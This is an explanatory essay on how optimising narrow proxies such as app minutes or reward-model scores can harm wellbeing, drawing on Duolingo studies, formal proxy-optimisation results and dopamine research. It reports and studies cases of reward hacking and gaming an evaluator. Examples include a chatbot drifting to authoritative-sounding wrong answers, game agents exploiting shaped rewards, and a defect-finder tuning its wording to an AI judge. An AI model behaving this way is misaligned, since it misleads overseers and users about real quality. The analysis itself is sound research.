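# Narrow reward-linked objectives and long-term human wellbeing

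## The claim and its premises

A narrow reward-linked objective is a goal that counts only some of what matters and whose score affects what a machine or institution does next. Common examples are minutes of app use, exam results and clicks on a news feed. Researchers in economics, psychology and computer science have argued that pursuing such a goal hard enough can damage other things people need to live well over years. It is much less settled how often this happens, and how badly, than that it can happen.

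Suppose a language-learning app uses software to decide which exercise each learner sees next, when to send reminders and how to rank learners against one another. Its engineers have set up the software to earn reward for every minute a learner spends in the app each day. The learners have other goals. In *The effects of frequency, duration, and intensity on L2 learning through Duolingo*, Sudina and Plonsky (2023) asked 287 people why they were studying Spanish or French as a second language (L2) on Duolingo, a popular language-learning app. Of these, 233 gave fun or leisure as a reason, 156 keeping their memory sharp, 154 travel and 104 social purposes. One such learner might hope that, a year from now, she will have enjoyed her evenings of practice and be able to talk with her husband's parents in Spanish. Minutes of use matter to her only to the extent that they help bring those things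 about.

### Three senses of reward

In machine learning, reward is a number that a system receives during training and that makes the behaviour preceding it more likely. Duolingo's reminder system, which the company described in *Hi, it's Duo* (2020), is a simple case. The software picks a message from a pool written by staff, sends it, and counts a "payout" if the learner then completes a lesson. In the data Duolingo released with the work, the learner has two hours to do so. Messages with a better record are sent more often, but the software marks down any that the learner has seen recently, because novelty wears off. The engineers calculated the first scores from about 200 million reminders. *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, Yancey and Settles's technical paper on the system, presents it as a way to optimise messages that apps send to increase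 and maintain engagement, meaning observed use such as clicks, minutes and return visits.

That payout is an entry in a table, and nobody feels it. Brain reward refers to the neural processes through which a person enjoys an outcome, seeks it out and learns from it. Our learner may feel a little pleasure when her streak, the number of consecutive days she has practised, goes up by one. An incentive is pay, rank, praise or a penalty that an institution attaches to a measured result. Her place on the weekly leaderboard is an incentive, and so is the bonus a product manager gets if average minutes rise. Any of these can occur without the others or depend on a different measure. A learner who practises out of guilt and enjoys none of it still generates reward for the software, and a manager's bonus can depend on minutes while the software trains on completed lessons.

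An objective is narrow when it responds to only some of the things that matter for the goal behind it. Daily minutes, for example, go up whether the learner meets new grammar or replays an easy matching game. An objective is reward-linked when the score feeds back into behaviour, as a reward to a machine or an incentive to people. A count of minutes stored in a database and never used would be just as narrow but would do no harm. To optimise is to search for ways of raising the score, and optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely the search goes. Choosing the better of two reminder texts is light pressure, while redesigning lessons, rankings and timing for each learner every day is heavy pressure. Long-term means over months and years, rather than the two hours after a reminder.

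### Goodhart's law

Minutes of use are a proxy, a measurable quantity pursued in place of the goal it should track. The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation set targets for the amount of money in the economy, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income until then. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that many of these relationships had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year he remarked that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the version most people know: "When a measure becomes a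 target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart himself calls his line a humorous throwaway that rested on limited observation, and he cannot have had many years of targeting to observe, since Argy, Brennan and Stevens date its adoption in a number of countries from around 1975. His line is a rule of thumb that leaves out the formal conditions that determine whether a given proxy fails, but it could apply to the app. Minutes and progress may rise together while nobody is trying to increase minutes, because keen learners do more of everything. Once the software tries to increase minutes, learners may spend the extra time on matching games without making much more progress.

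### Wellbeing and needs

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers mostly explain it by the balance of pleasure over pain, by how far the person gets what she wants, or by a list of goods such as friendship, knowledge and health that benefit her whether or not she enjoys or wants them. The dispute between these views is old and unresolved, and the choice of view can change the verdict on the app. Someone who spends a year on easy games may have enjoyed most of her evenings, missed the conversation she hoped for and learned little, so her year could count as a good one on the first view but not on the other two. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, do not choose between these views. They treat immediate satisfaction as an incomplete and sometimes misleading guide, and give the example of an athlete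 whose painful training session leaves her proud.

Some parts of wellbeing, such as health, are needs, meaning that their lack damages a life and other goods cannot fully replace them. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits*, Deci and Ryan (2000) proposed three psychological needs as part of their self-determination theory: autonomy, which is acting from one's own will; competence, which is being effective at what one does; and relatedness, which is connection with other people. They distinguish needs from motives by what happens when each goes unmet. Many people thrive without power or great possessions, so the desire for power is a motive. But they assert that no one develops in a healthy way while neglecting any of the three needs, whether or not the person values it. One of their examples is a man who becomes absorbed in playing a piece of music at the keyboard. He would not get the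 same pleasure if someone forced him to play, or if the piece were too hard for him.

This is a strong hypothesis, since a few clear cases of people flourishing without one of the three would be strong evidence against it. If it is right, an app cannot make up for a learner's lost evenings with friends by giving her a larger vocabulary.

### The four premises

With these terms in place, the argument against narrow reward-linked objectives has four premises:

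1. The objective leaves out things that matter for wellbeing, or gives them the wrong weight.
2. Optimising it harder makes those things worse.
3. The loss outweighs the gain.
4. Nothing corrects the course in time.

If all four premises are true, people end up worse off than they began. The argument fails if any premise is false, so a reader who gives each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about a 41 per cent chance.

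For the app, the first premise is close to certain. Duolingo's *Time spent learning well*, an undated post about how the company measures learning from day to day, describes running into it more than once. Staff began by counting completed sessions, but found that this favoured people who ground through short, easy ones. They switched to minutes, then found that minutes were unequal too, because learners meet new material in lessons along the main course path. The formula they settled on counts a minute on the path in full and a minute of any other learning at half. This corrects the weighting within learning, but still leaves out sleep, friendships and whatever else the learner might have done with the evening.

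Leaving something out of an objective does not necessarily damage it, which many versions of the argument overlook. More minutes on the app could mean that people learn more Spanish. Duolingo makes this case in its company handbook, which defends prioritising user retention because learning a language takes regular practice over long periods. Premise 2 holds only if the extra minutes take time from something that matters, such as sleep, an evening class or harder exercises that learners abandon for easier ones, or if they change why people practise. *When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on an "over-justification effect", in which people who start to receive rewards for something they used to do for its own sake come to do it for the rewards. The paper notes that the effect depends on the kind of reward. Positive feedback can strengthen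 a learner's own interest, while competition and performance-based prizes have been criticised for weakening it.

Weighing the loss against the gain is even harder, because it requires measuring Spanish, pleasure and lost sleep on a single scale. A moderate loss of time with friends might outweigh a large gain in vocabulary if, as Deci and Ryan hypothesize, the learner's needs cannot substitute for one another, but it might not if more of one good can make up for less of another.

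Correction can come from the learner quitting, a rival building a better app, or the company changing its measure. Duolingo changed its measure over several years. When learners were earning points in bulk at the end of the month to finish a monthly challenge, staff rebuilt the challenge around varied tasks. They also raised the points for lessons on the main path, and report that the full change added roughly 1.8 million minutes a day. This is a favourable case because the correction also benefited the company. Anderson and colleagues, writing about chatbots, argue that revenue and retention targets favour continued use even where less use would be better for the person. They add that correction is also technically difficult because the outcomes that matter arrive late and are hard to observe, so training relies on whatever signal is plentiful.

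Deci and Ryan's work gives another reason to doubt that the learner's own behaviour would reveal a problem. They observe that a hungry person looks harder for food, whereas people whose psychological needs go unmet often settle for substitutes and make fewer direct attempts to meet those needs. On this view, a lonely learner might spend more time on her streak, which the software would count as a success.

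### Shortfall and net harm

Critics of narrow objectives often treat two complaints as one. The first is that there is a shortfall, an outcome worse than the best attainable but possibly better than the starting point. The second is that there is net harm, an outcome worse than the starting point. If W₀ is the learner's wellbeing when she installs the app, W₁ her wellbeing a year later and W* the best she could have reached in that year, there is a shortfall when W₁ < W* and net harm when W₁ < W₀.

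Suppose that W₀ is zero, that an app built around her own goals would have brought her to 10, and that the app built around minutes brings her to 4. She is 6 points short of what she could have had, but still better off than before. The app would do her net harm only if it took away more than it gave. For example, learning Spanish might add 4 points while the late nights and the dropped evening class took away 7, leaving her at −3.

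A shortfall is much easier to establish because it only requires showing that something better was achievable. Sudina and Plonsky's data come fairly close to showing this. Over six months, their learners spent between about 4 and 379 hours in the app, yet total minutes had almost no correlation with gains on an oral test (r = .01, on a scale where 0 is no linear relation and 1 is a perfect one) and only a weak one with gains on a written test (r = .20). The number of lessons completed correlated more strongly with gains on both the oral test (r = .21) and the written test (r = .26). It is a reasonable guess that an app designed to increase lessons completed would teach more than one designed to increase minutes, but the data don't establish this, because the learners chose for themselves how to use the app and the difference between the two correlations on the written test is small.

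The same data don't support a claim of net harm. Average scores rose on both tests by roughly a third of a standard deviation. The learners' self-rated motivation fell from 3.55 to 3.30 on a five-point scale, but that could happen in any six months of study. It is also hard to credit the gains to the app with much confidence. Sudina and Plonsky had no comparison group of non-users, and of the 787 people who took the first test, they could use only the 287 who kept logging in at least twice a week and came back for the second. Anyone for whom the app worked out badly had probably stopped using it. To show net harm, a researcher would have to follow those people as well, measure other parts of users' lives starting before they signed up, and estimate how they would have fared without the app.

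### "Can diverge" and "tends to diverge"

One sound case is enough to show that a narrow objective can diverge from the goal behind it. Hadi Mogavi and colleagues provide one for learning, though not for wellbeing as a whole. They analysed 357 posts and 30,618 comments from Duolingo's forums and interviewed 15 users about "gamification misuse", their term for fixating on points, badges and rankings so much that it distracts from learning. They found that some users do this, and some said it had wasted their time.

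The study by Hadi Mogavi and colleagues does not show how many users misuse the app in this way. The researchers interviewed only people who had already done so. Complaints about misuse made up around 21 per cent of the forum material, but the researchers had collected that material by searching for words such as "cheat", "useless" and "harmful", so the figure does not represent users in general.

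The claim that narrow objectives tend to diverge from wellbeing is about how often they diverge and by how much. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) defend a general tendency. They argue that whenever people select or pay on the basis of an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy worse. They also say that the result is often only a partial failure or divergence. The pressure can be weak, or people can resist it, like the Duolingo staff who rewrote the formula. Good evidence on the app would come from randomly assigning learners to a version trained on minutes or one trained on something closer to their goals, then testing their Spanish a year later and asking about their sleep, their friends and whether they were glad of the time they spent. Testing the claim about narrow objectives in general would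 require similar evidence from many apps and institutions, including those that people had little reason to study because nothing went wrong.

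## When maximising a partial measure makes things worse

Premise 2, that optimising a narrow objective harder worsens the things it leaves out, holds only in some cases. Mathematical models cannot show how common those cases are, but they can show what must be true of the measure, and of the resources it competes for, for this harm to occur.

### Several goods and one budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world as a list of L numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about. For the learner, these might be her Spanish, her sleep and her friendships. Her true utility, U, rises when any attribute rises. A constraint function, C, does too, and only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute also has a lower limit. An optimiser, which the paper calls a robot, maximises a proxy that counts only J of the L attributes, where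 J < L. The only assumptions about its path are that it changes the state gradually, keeps it feasible, and ends with the proxy as high as it can go.

If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower limit there. Suppose instead that the learner still slept more than the minimum in that state. Cutting her sleep by a few minutes would not change the proxy score, because the proxy does not count sleep, but it would free some resources, because every attribute uses them. The robot could use those resources for a little more Spanish, which the proxy does count, and raise the score. The original state therefore did not have the highest possible score, so the robot would not have settled on it. The same reasoning applies to her friendships.

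The proof also covers proxies that have no value of their own. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proxy has to rise with the things it counts, but true utility need not. Minutes in an app are one such proxy, since they use up the learner's evenings whether or not they bring progress.

The proof requires that goods compete for a shared budget. If a rested learner remembers more words, cutting her sleep makes Spanish harder to learn, and a robot scored only on her Spanish may do better by letting her sleep. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for goods that use up time, money or attention without helping to produce the measured result.

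Even when the omitted attributes fall to their minimum, the person may be no worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their own result "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives a case with two goods, x and y, a budget of x + y ≤ 5, a true utility of x + 2y and a proxy that counts only y. Maximising the proxy takes x to its lower limit but also produces the highest true utility available, because a unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x and is worth twice as much. In this case premise 2 is true, but premise 3, that the loss outweighs the gain, is false.

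Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the opposite case with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. When the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality, true utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. Something similar happens with every other pair. If none of the four can go below zero, the highest possible total is 20, with each at 5. Maximising the sum of only the first two raises them to about 7.1 each but reduces the others to zero, for a total of about 14.1. These figures follow from assumed equations and are not evidence about any real feed.

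### From shortfall to net harm

Neth's main example has two goods, happiness and beauty, which are replaced here with Spanish (x) and friendships (y). True utility is x + y, neither good can fall below zero, and the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each further unit of a good uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state splits the budget equally, at about (3.32, 3.32), and has a true utility of about 6.64. Maximising a proxy that counts only x leads to about (4.25, 0), which has a true utility of about 4.25.

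Suppose that the learner starts at (3, 3), which is worth 6 and leaves a fifth of the budget unspent. If the software uses up the spare budget before it cuts into her friendships, she passes through these states:

| Spanish (x) | Friendships (y) | Budget used | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 20 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 20 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 20 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 20 | 4.25 |

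Her first gains in Spanish require no sacrifice. After that, every gain comes at the expense of her friendships, and each unit of friendship she gives up adds less Spanish than the one before. The last adds only 0.08. Her total ends 1.75 below where it started (the net harm) and about 2.4 below the best she could have reached (the shortfall). Another learner, who starts at (2, 2) with a total of 4, could use her spare budget to reach (4, 2) and then follow the same path. She would also end at 4.25, with the same shortfall, but for her that is a gain of 0.25. In this model, the people most exposed to net harm are those whose lives were already going well in several respects.

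Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell identify compactness as a general condition under which true utility falls. For any chosen level of utility, the set of states within the budget that are worth at least that much must be closed and bounded, so that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the budget or drops below the level. This test ignores the lower limits on attributes. The condition tends to hold where each good brings diminishing returns for the resources it uses. When it holds, they prove that pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually takes true utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the value of the learner's friendships could fall to −10, for instance, the same proxy would take her to about (4.32, −10), worth −5.68.

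Neth considers this condition too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the harm depends on how low the lower limit is, and that limit may not be very low. Compactness holds for both learners, but only one ends up worse off than she began. Even she would finish with the 6 she started with if she kept two units of friendship whatever the app did, because the app could then take her no further than (4, 2). Most apps control only a small part of a user's life, so limits of this kind are probably common.

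The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. Suppose we rescale the learner's utility to run between 0 and 1 while keeping all the states in the same order. The proxy still leads her to the same poor state, but compactness fails because every feasible state has a utility of at least 0 and, without the lower limits, the set of feasible states is unbounded.

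Neth proposes two conditions in its place. One, Minimal Balance, holds if every best attainable state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy takes all the omitted features to their minimum, so it cannot reach a best state. The condition assumes very little, since it fails only if someone could have the best life open to her with every unmeasured good at its lowest level.

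Actual Balance, the condition for net harm, holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. The learner at (3, 3) meets it because the best she can do with no friendships is 4.25. The learner at (2, 2) does not meet it. Neth finds the condition plausible wherever an omitted feature contributes a lot to the whole. For example, if a university department maximised its number of publications, no quantity of papers would make up for all of them being insignificant.

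Actual Balance is a much stronger assumption than Minimal Balance, and it assumes most of the conclusion. To apply it to an app, a researcher would have to know that no amount of Spanish could compensate the learner for having no friends, and that the app could in fact leave her with none. Whether Spanish could compensate her depends on how well one good can replace another. Adding x and y treats a unit of Spanish as full compensation for a unit of friendship. If friendship is a need that other goods cannot fully replace, as Deci and Ryan claim, multiplying x and y may be a better model. The starting points are then worth 9 and 4 and the final state is worth 0, so both learners suffer net harm.

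Neither condition requires a precise measure of wellbeing. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance depends only on how states rank. This is useful when theories of wellbeing differ, although people who rank the states differently may still reach different conclusions about the same app.

### Rare outputs that score well for the wrong reason

Optimisation can also go wrong when nothing competes for a budget, if the score contains errors. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyses this for language models trained on human feedback. The training makes a system more likely to produce outputs that score highly on a reward model, a separate program trained to predict which outputs people prefer. Gans writes the score as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is true quality, s is a spurious feature that people happened to favour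 in the training comparisons, and α is the weight on quality. After training, the probability of each output is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

In an invented example, a learner asks a chatbot about a point of grammar, and the chatbot has three possible replies. A vague reply has quality 0.5, a clear one has quality 1, and a wrong one that sounds authoritative has quality 0. The score gives quality a weight of only α = 0.4 and gives the remaining 0.6 to sounding authoritative, so the vague reply scores 0.2, the clear one 0.4 and the wrong one 0.6. Before training, the chatbot gives the vague reply 70 per cent of the time, the clear one 29 per cent and the wrong one 1 per cent.

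| Pressure (1/λ) | Share of wrong replies | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.39 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The average score rises throughout. Quality also rises at first, because light optimisation mostly replaces vague replies with clear ones, but it collapses as the wrong reply comes to dominate. An engineer who had tested the score beforehand would have found little to worry about, because score and quality have a correlation of about 0.8 across the chatbot's original replies.

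A score that matches quality well on average therefore gives little protection under heavy optimisation pressure, because the result then depends almost entirely on which output scores highest. If α were 0.6 in this example, the clear reply would score highest and unlimited pressure would produce it every time. Gans proves that when the score equals true quality, training of this kind never leaves expected quality lower than it started, however strong the optimisation. Some errors are also harmless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output, which still ranks them correctly.

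The problem can arise without any retraining. Some systems draw several candidate replies and return the one with the highest score. With the numbers above, at least one wrong reply appears in about 4 per cent of batches of four and about 63 per cent of batches of a hundred. In each of those batches, the system returns a wrong reply because it scores highest.

### Means treated as ends

An objective can also reward a step towards a goal when only the goal has value. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with a system that moves between three states. It earns 0 in the common state, −1 in the means state and a large reward in the end state. Each attempt to move from the common state to the means has only a small chance of success. From the means, the system can move on to the end, after which it returns to the common state. If the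 end is worth 100 and the chance is one in a hundred, a system that always tries to move on averages about 0.97 per step.

Suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 5 for being at the means, instead of −1. A system that stays there earns 5 at every step. One that carries on collects 100 at the end, but then waits about a hundred steps for its next chance, so it averages about 1.03 per step. Staying is therefore the best policy under the mistaken reward, even though its true average is −1, the worst possible in this example.

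Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly blending the reward for being in a state with the value of what the state leads to has the same result, as long as the end is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version for later work. They also identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable: the valuable states cannot be reached often, and there are promising states that are easy to repeat but bring little or no benefit in themselves. Learning a language has a similar structure. The learner may see her husband's parents twice a year, but she can finish a lesson any evening. The fit is loose, though, because lessons do teach her something.

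Engineers can introduce this error by accident when they infer a reward function from human choices. In a common method, people watch pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and pick the one they prefer. Someone may prefer a clip of a game character climbing towards a key because the key will bring points later. The method assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards already in it, so it attaches the expected points to the climbing itself. Marklund and colleagues show that when people compare single moves in this way, the learned reward, given enough data, consists entirely of what each state leads to.

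There are documented cases from games and simulations. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, a system learned to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward function of this type. The player has to use a ladder to get a key needed to complete the level, which ends the game. The trained system stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to its destination, and it learned to ride in circles around it. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder that earns reward each time a patient resists a compulsion for a minute. It would earn nothing more from a cured patient, so it could earn the most reward by repeating short exercises indefinitely. No one has reported such a therapist, and its maker would presumably fix that particular fault once somebody noticed it.

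Engineers reward intermediate steps because systems learn faster when rewards come often. This is not always a mistake, and in 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell published a way to do it without changing the ranking of policies.

### How the gap grows with optimisation pressure

Early evidence on real models comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied what happened as language models were optimised further against reward models. Wahi describes the pattern now associated with this work, in which the reward-model score keeps rising while an independent measure of quality first improves and then declines. Both tables above show this pattern with invented numbers, and this work shows that it also occurs in real models. We can infer little from this about where quality would peak for a system built today, and the study measured the quality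 of a model's outputs rather than of anyone's life over months or years.

According to Wahi's summary, later work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on systems that select among candidate outputs found that true quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Knowing that a proxy is imperfect is not enough to predict which of these will happen. The grammar example can produce at least three of them. Heavy pressure ends in success with α at 0.6 and in collapse with α at 0.4. If the wrong reply had been common from the beginning, quality would have fallen at once.

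A score can also rise while the outcome that matters stays the same. Wahi describes an automated system for finding defects whose written instructions could be revised repeatedly. One revision raised the share of its explanations that an AI judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, because the system had begun to use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of reported defects that were real did not change. This is a single case from the developer's own work, but it suggests that a misleading score may waste effort without making the outcome worse.

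No simple measure of optimisation pressure predicts how much damage it will do. Researchers often measure how far a system's behaviour has moved from where it started. Wahi argues that this distance can, under certain conditions, limit the gap between score and quality, but that it does not rank methods by how vulnerable they are. A system can move far in a direction where the score is accurate, or move only slightly and reach an error that was close by from the start, as sometimes happens after one line of new instructions.

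### Capability and time

The most pessimistic result concerns systems far more capable than a lesson scheduler. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) first compare two robots. One has random, untrained controls, so it falls over and does little good or harm. The other is superintelligent and pursues a random goal, and it is competent enough that it might rearrange the world in ways people could not survive. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable system that maximises a fixed proxy will do worse than random behaviour unless the proxy contains a very large amount of information about what its designers value.

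Their theorem sets a minimum for that information of roughly D/p bits, where p is a capable system's best chance of bringing about any particular outcome named in advance, and D measures how far the safety standard lies above the results of pursuing an arbitrary goal. The minimum depends heavily on these values. If p is one in a million, the safety standard is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields 0.01, it is about 2.3 million bits, or some 300 kilobytes, which is a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be vastly larger. For a system that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would have to describe millions or billions of safe outcomes in case the first ones proved unattainable.

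The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about another. People's values for different outcomes are related. For example, someone who minds losing sleep on Monday will almost certainly mind losing it on Tuesday. The paper includes a second version in which outcomes form groups of equal value, and argues that the requirement would remain large. This version still allows no inference from one group to another. Both versions treat the objective as fixed before the system learns about its environment.

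The same paper contains a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. It concerns a system that departs from harmless default behaviour only as far as a limited amount of optimisation pressure allows. Unless the harmless options are all certain to turn out equally well, there is some combination of proxy and pressure at which the system does better than the default, however little information the designer can supply. The law doesn't identify this combination or show that the gain will be large, and a company's existing measure and level of pressure may be very different from it.

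As Neth acknowledges, the long-run results describe where optimisation ends up, and estimating how quickly it gets there would require further assumptions about the route. An app could improve its users' lives for ten years before the losses outweighed the gains, or damage them in the first week. It might also never get near the maximum, because users, rivals and events keep changing the conditions. The remedies Neth considers, such as changing the proxy or stopping when things get worse, depend on someone noticing the decline. For the learner who started at (3, 3), the Spanish score alone wouldn't reveal it, because the score keeps rising from 3 to 4.25 even though her life as a whole begins to get worse at 3.58.

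## What reward does in the brain

In the models above, an optimiser changes a person's life from outside, but people themselves also learn from rewards. Much of that learning depends on dopamine, a chemical that some midbrain nerve cells release in other parts of the brain. Most researchers who study pleasure and motivation no longer describe dopamine as the brain's pleasure signal, as popular accounts often do, because animals and people will work hard for things they enjoy no more than before, and occasionally for things they do not enjoy at all.

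### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds, newly arrived at McGill University in Montreal, implanted an electrode in a rat's brain. He was aiming for an area involved in sleep but missed it. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, quotes Olds's account of what followed. Whenever the rat entered one corner of its box, the experimenters passed a mild current through the electrode, and the rat kept coming back to that corner. By rewarding each step with current, they could lead it almost anywhere. They then withheld food for 24 hours and put the rat in a T-shaped maze, with food at the end of both arms and stimulation halfway along the right one. The rat learned to go to the halfway point, always stopped there, and never reached the food.

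In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats press a lever to send electric current into their own brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each rat had three hours with the current connected and then 30 minutes without it, and the experimenters recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed the lever at least once. The current made rats press more at some brain sites and avoid the lever at others, but at many sites it made no difference.

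Later experiments measured how strong the effect was. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) reported that a rat in the test box would step on the pedal by accident about 25 times in the first hour, and five times an hour or less after that. A rat with an electrode at a rewarding site pressed it at least 200 times in the first hour. Rates of 5,000 an hour were common at the back of the hypothalamus, a region that helps control hunger and other drives, and the highest rates reached 7,000. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to get more stimulation, enduring more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would for a meal.

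Olds considered whether the small box was simply producing a compulsion to press, so he had rats run a maze for the stimulation instead. Over four days, their average time on the first run of the day, before they had received any current, fell from more than 100 seconds to 12. They evidently remembered the reward and ran to get it.

The rats' appetite for stimulation depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode near the front of the brain pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had access for one hour or all 24. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no such satiation.

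The best-known claim about these animals is that they would starve themselves to keep receiving the current. In *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) tested food-deprived rats that could press for food or stimulation during a short daily session, the only time food was available. Some rats with hypothalamic electrodes spent the session on stimulation and would have starved if this had continued. *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a later experiment and presents it as a refutation of the claim. Rats received continuous stimulation of a major reward pathway for up to six weeks. They initially lost weight, but their weight stabilised within one to three weeks and then rose while the current was still on.

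The refutation is weaker than it sounds, because these rats received the stimulation without having to do anything, so they could eat without losing any of it. The earlier rats had to stop pressing to eat. Together, the two results suggest that the danger arose because pressing and eating competed for a short period of time, much as goods compete in models where they share a budget, and that the stimulation did not simply abolish hunger.

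An electrode excites every kind of cell near its tip, so Olds could not tell which cells mattered. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* describes how experiments with increasingly specific drugs built a consensus that dopamine neurons play a crucial part. Optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light, has since allowed more direct tests. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues (2013) found that mice learned to press a lever for stimulation of dopamine neurons alone, with no natural reward. Their pressing did not decline the way pressing for food does as an animal fills up.

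Stimulation can also reverse a preference between natural rewards. In *Nesfatin-1 decreases the motivational and rewarding value of food*, eight well-fed mice could drink either sugar water or water with sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. Sugar water made up 81.7 per cent of what they drank. When every third lick at the sucralose bottle also triggered a pulse of dopamine-neuron activity, that share fell to 19.9 per cent. Pairing the pulses with plain water had a smaller effect, reducing the sugar share from 84.6 to 53.3 per cent.

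Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, credits Olds and Milner with having "brought pleasure into the brain". The experimenters observed only that the rat pressed a lever, though it was natural to assume that a rat pressing 5,000 times an hour was enjoying itself.

### Reward prediction error

One influential account holds that dopamine is a signal for learning. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. The usual formula is:

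δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward arriving now, V(now) is the future reward the animal expected from the situation it was in, and V(next) is the future reward it expects from the situation it has just entered. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. When δ is positive, things have turned out better than expected, and the animal raises V(now) by a fraction of δ. The formula comes from temporal-difference learning, a method computer scientists developed for machines.

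Suppose that a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 follows a second later. For simplicity, let γ be 1, let the animal correct half of each error, and let V stay at 0 between trials. On the first trial the light has no value yet and the juice is a complete surprise, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 and the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial the light itself produces an error, δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The juice is now half expected, so its error falls to δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

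| Trial | Error at the light | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 1 | about 0 |
| After training, juice withheld | 1 | −1 |

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes recordings that Wolfram Schultz and colleagues made from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came without warning. Once a monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the neurons fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate when the juice was due.

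A signal like this is a poor guide to how much reward an animal gets or how much the animal enjoys it. The tenth drop of juice is identical to the first but produces almost no error. An animal that expects five drops and gets four has an error of −1, while one that expects none and gets one has an error of +1.

The match between the formula and the recordings does not establish what the signal does. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques*, monkeys chose between two cues that predicted the same juice, one of which also predicted stimulation of their dopamine neurons. They placed a higher value on the cue that predicted stimulation. Dopamine could have this effect by teaching animals which option to choose or by making whatever accompanies it more attractive.

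### Wanting without liking

To measure pleasure in animals that cannot describe it, researchers need a sign other than how hard the animals work for a reward. Human babies, apes and rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge used these reactions to measure liking, the pleasure of a taste as it is tasted. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall that they both initially believed dopamine caused pleasure. If it did, blocking dopamine should have reduced the rats' reactions to sugar.

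Drugs that blocked dopamine receptors left rats' reactions to taste unchanged, and so did a toxin that destroyed almost all of the relevant dopamine connections. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum, the main area these connections supply, never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. But when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do.

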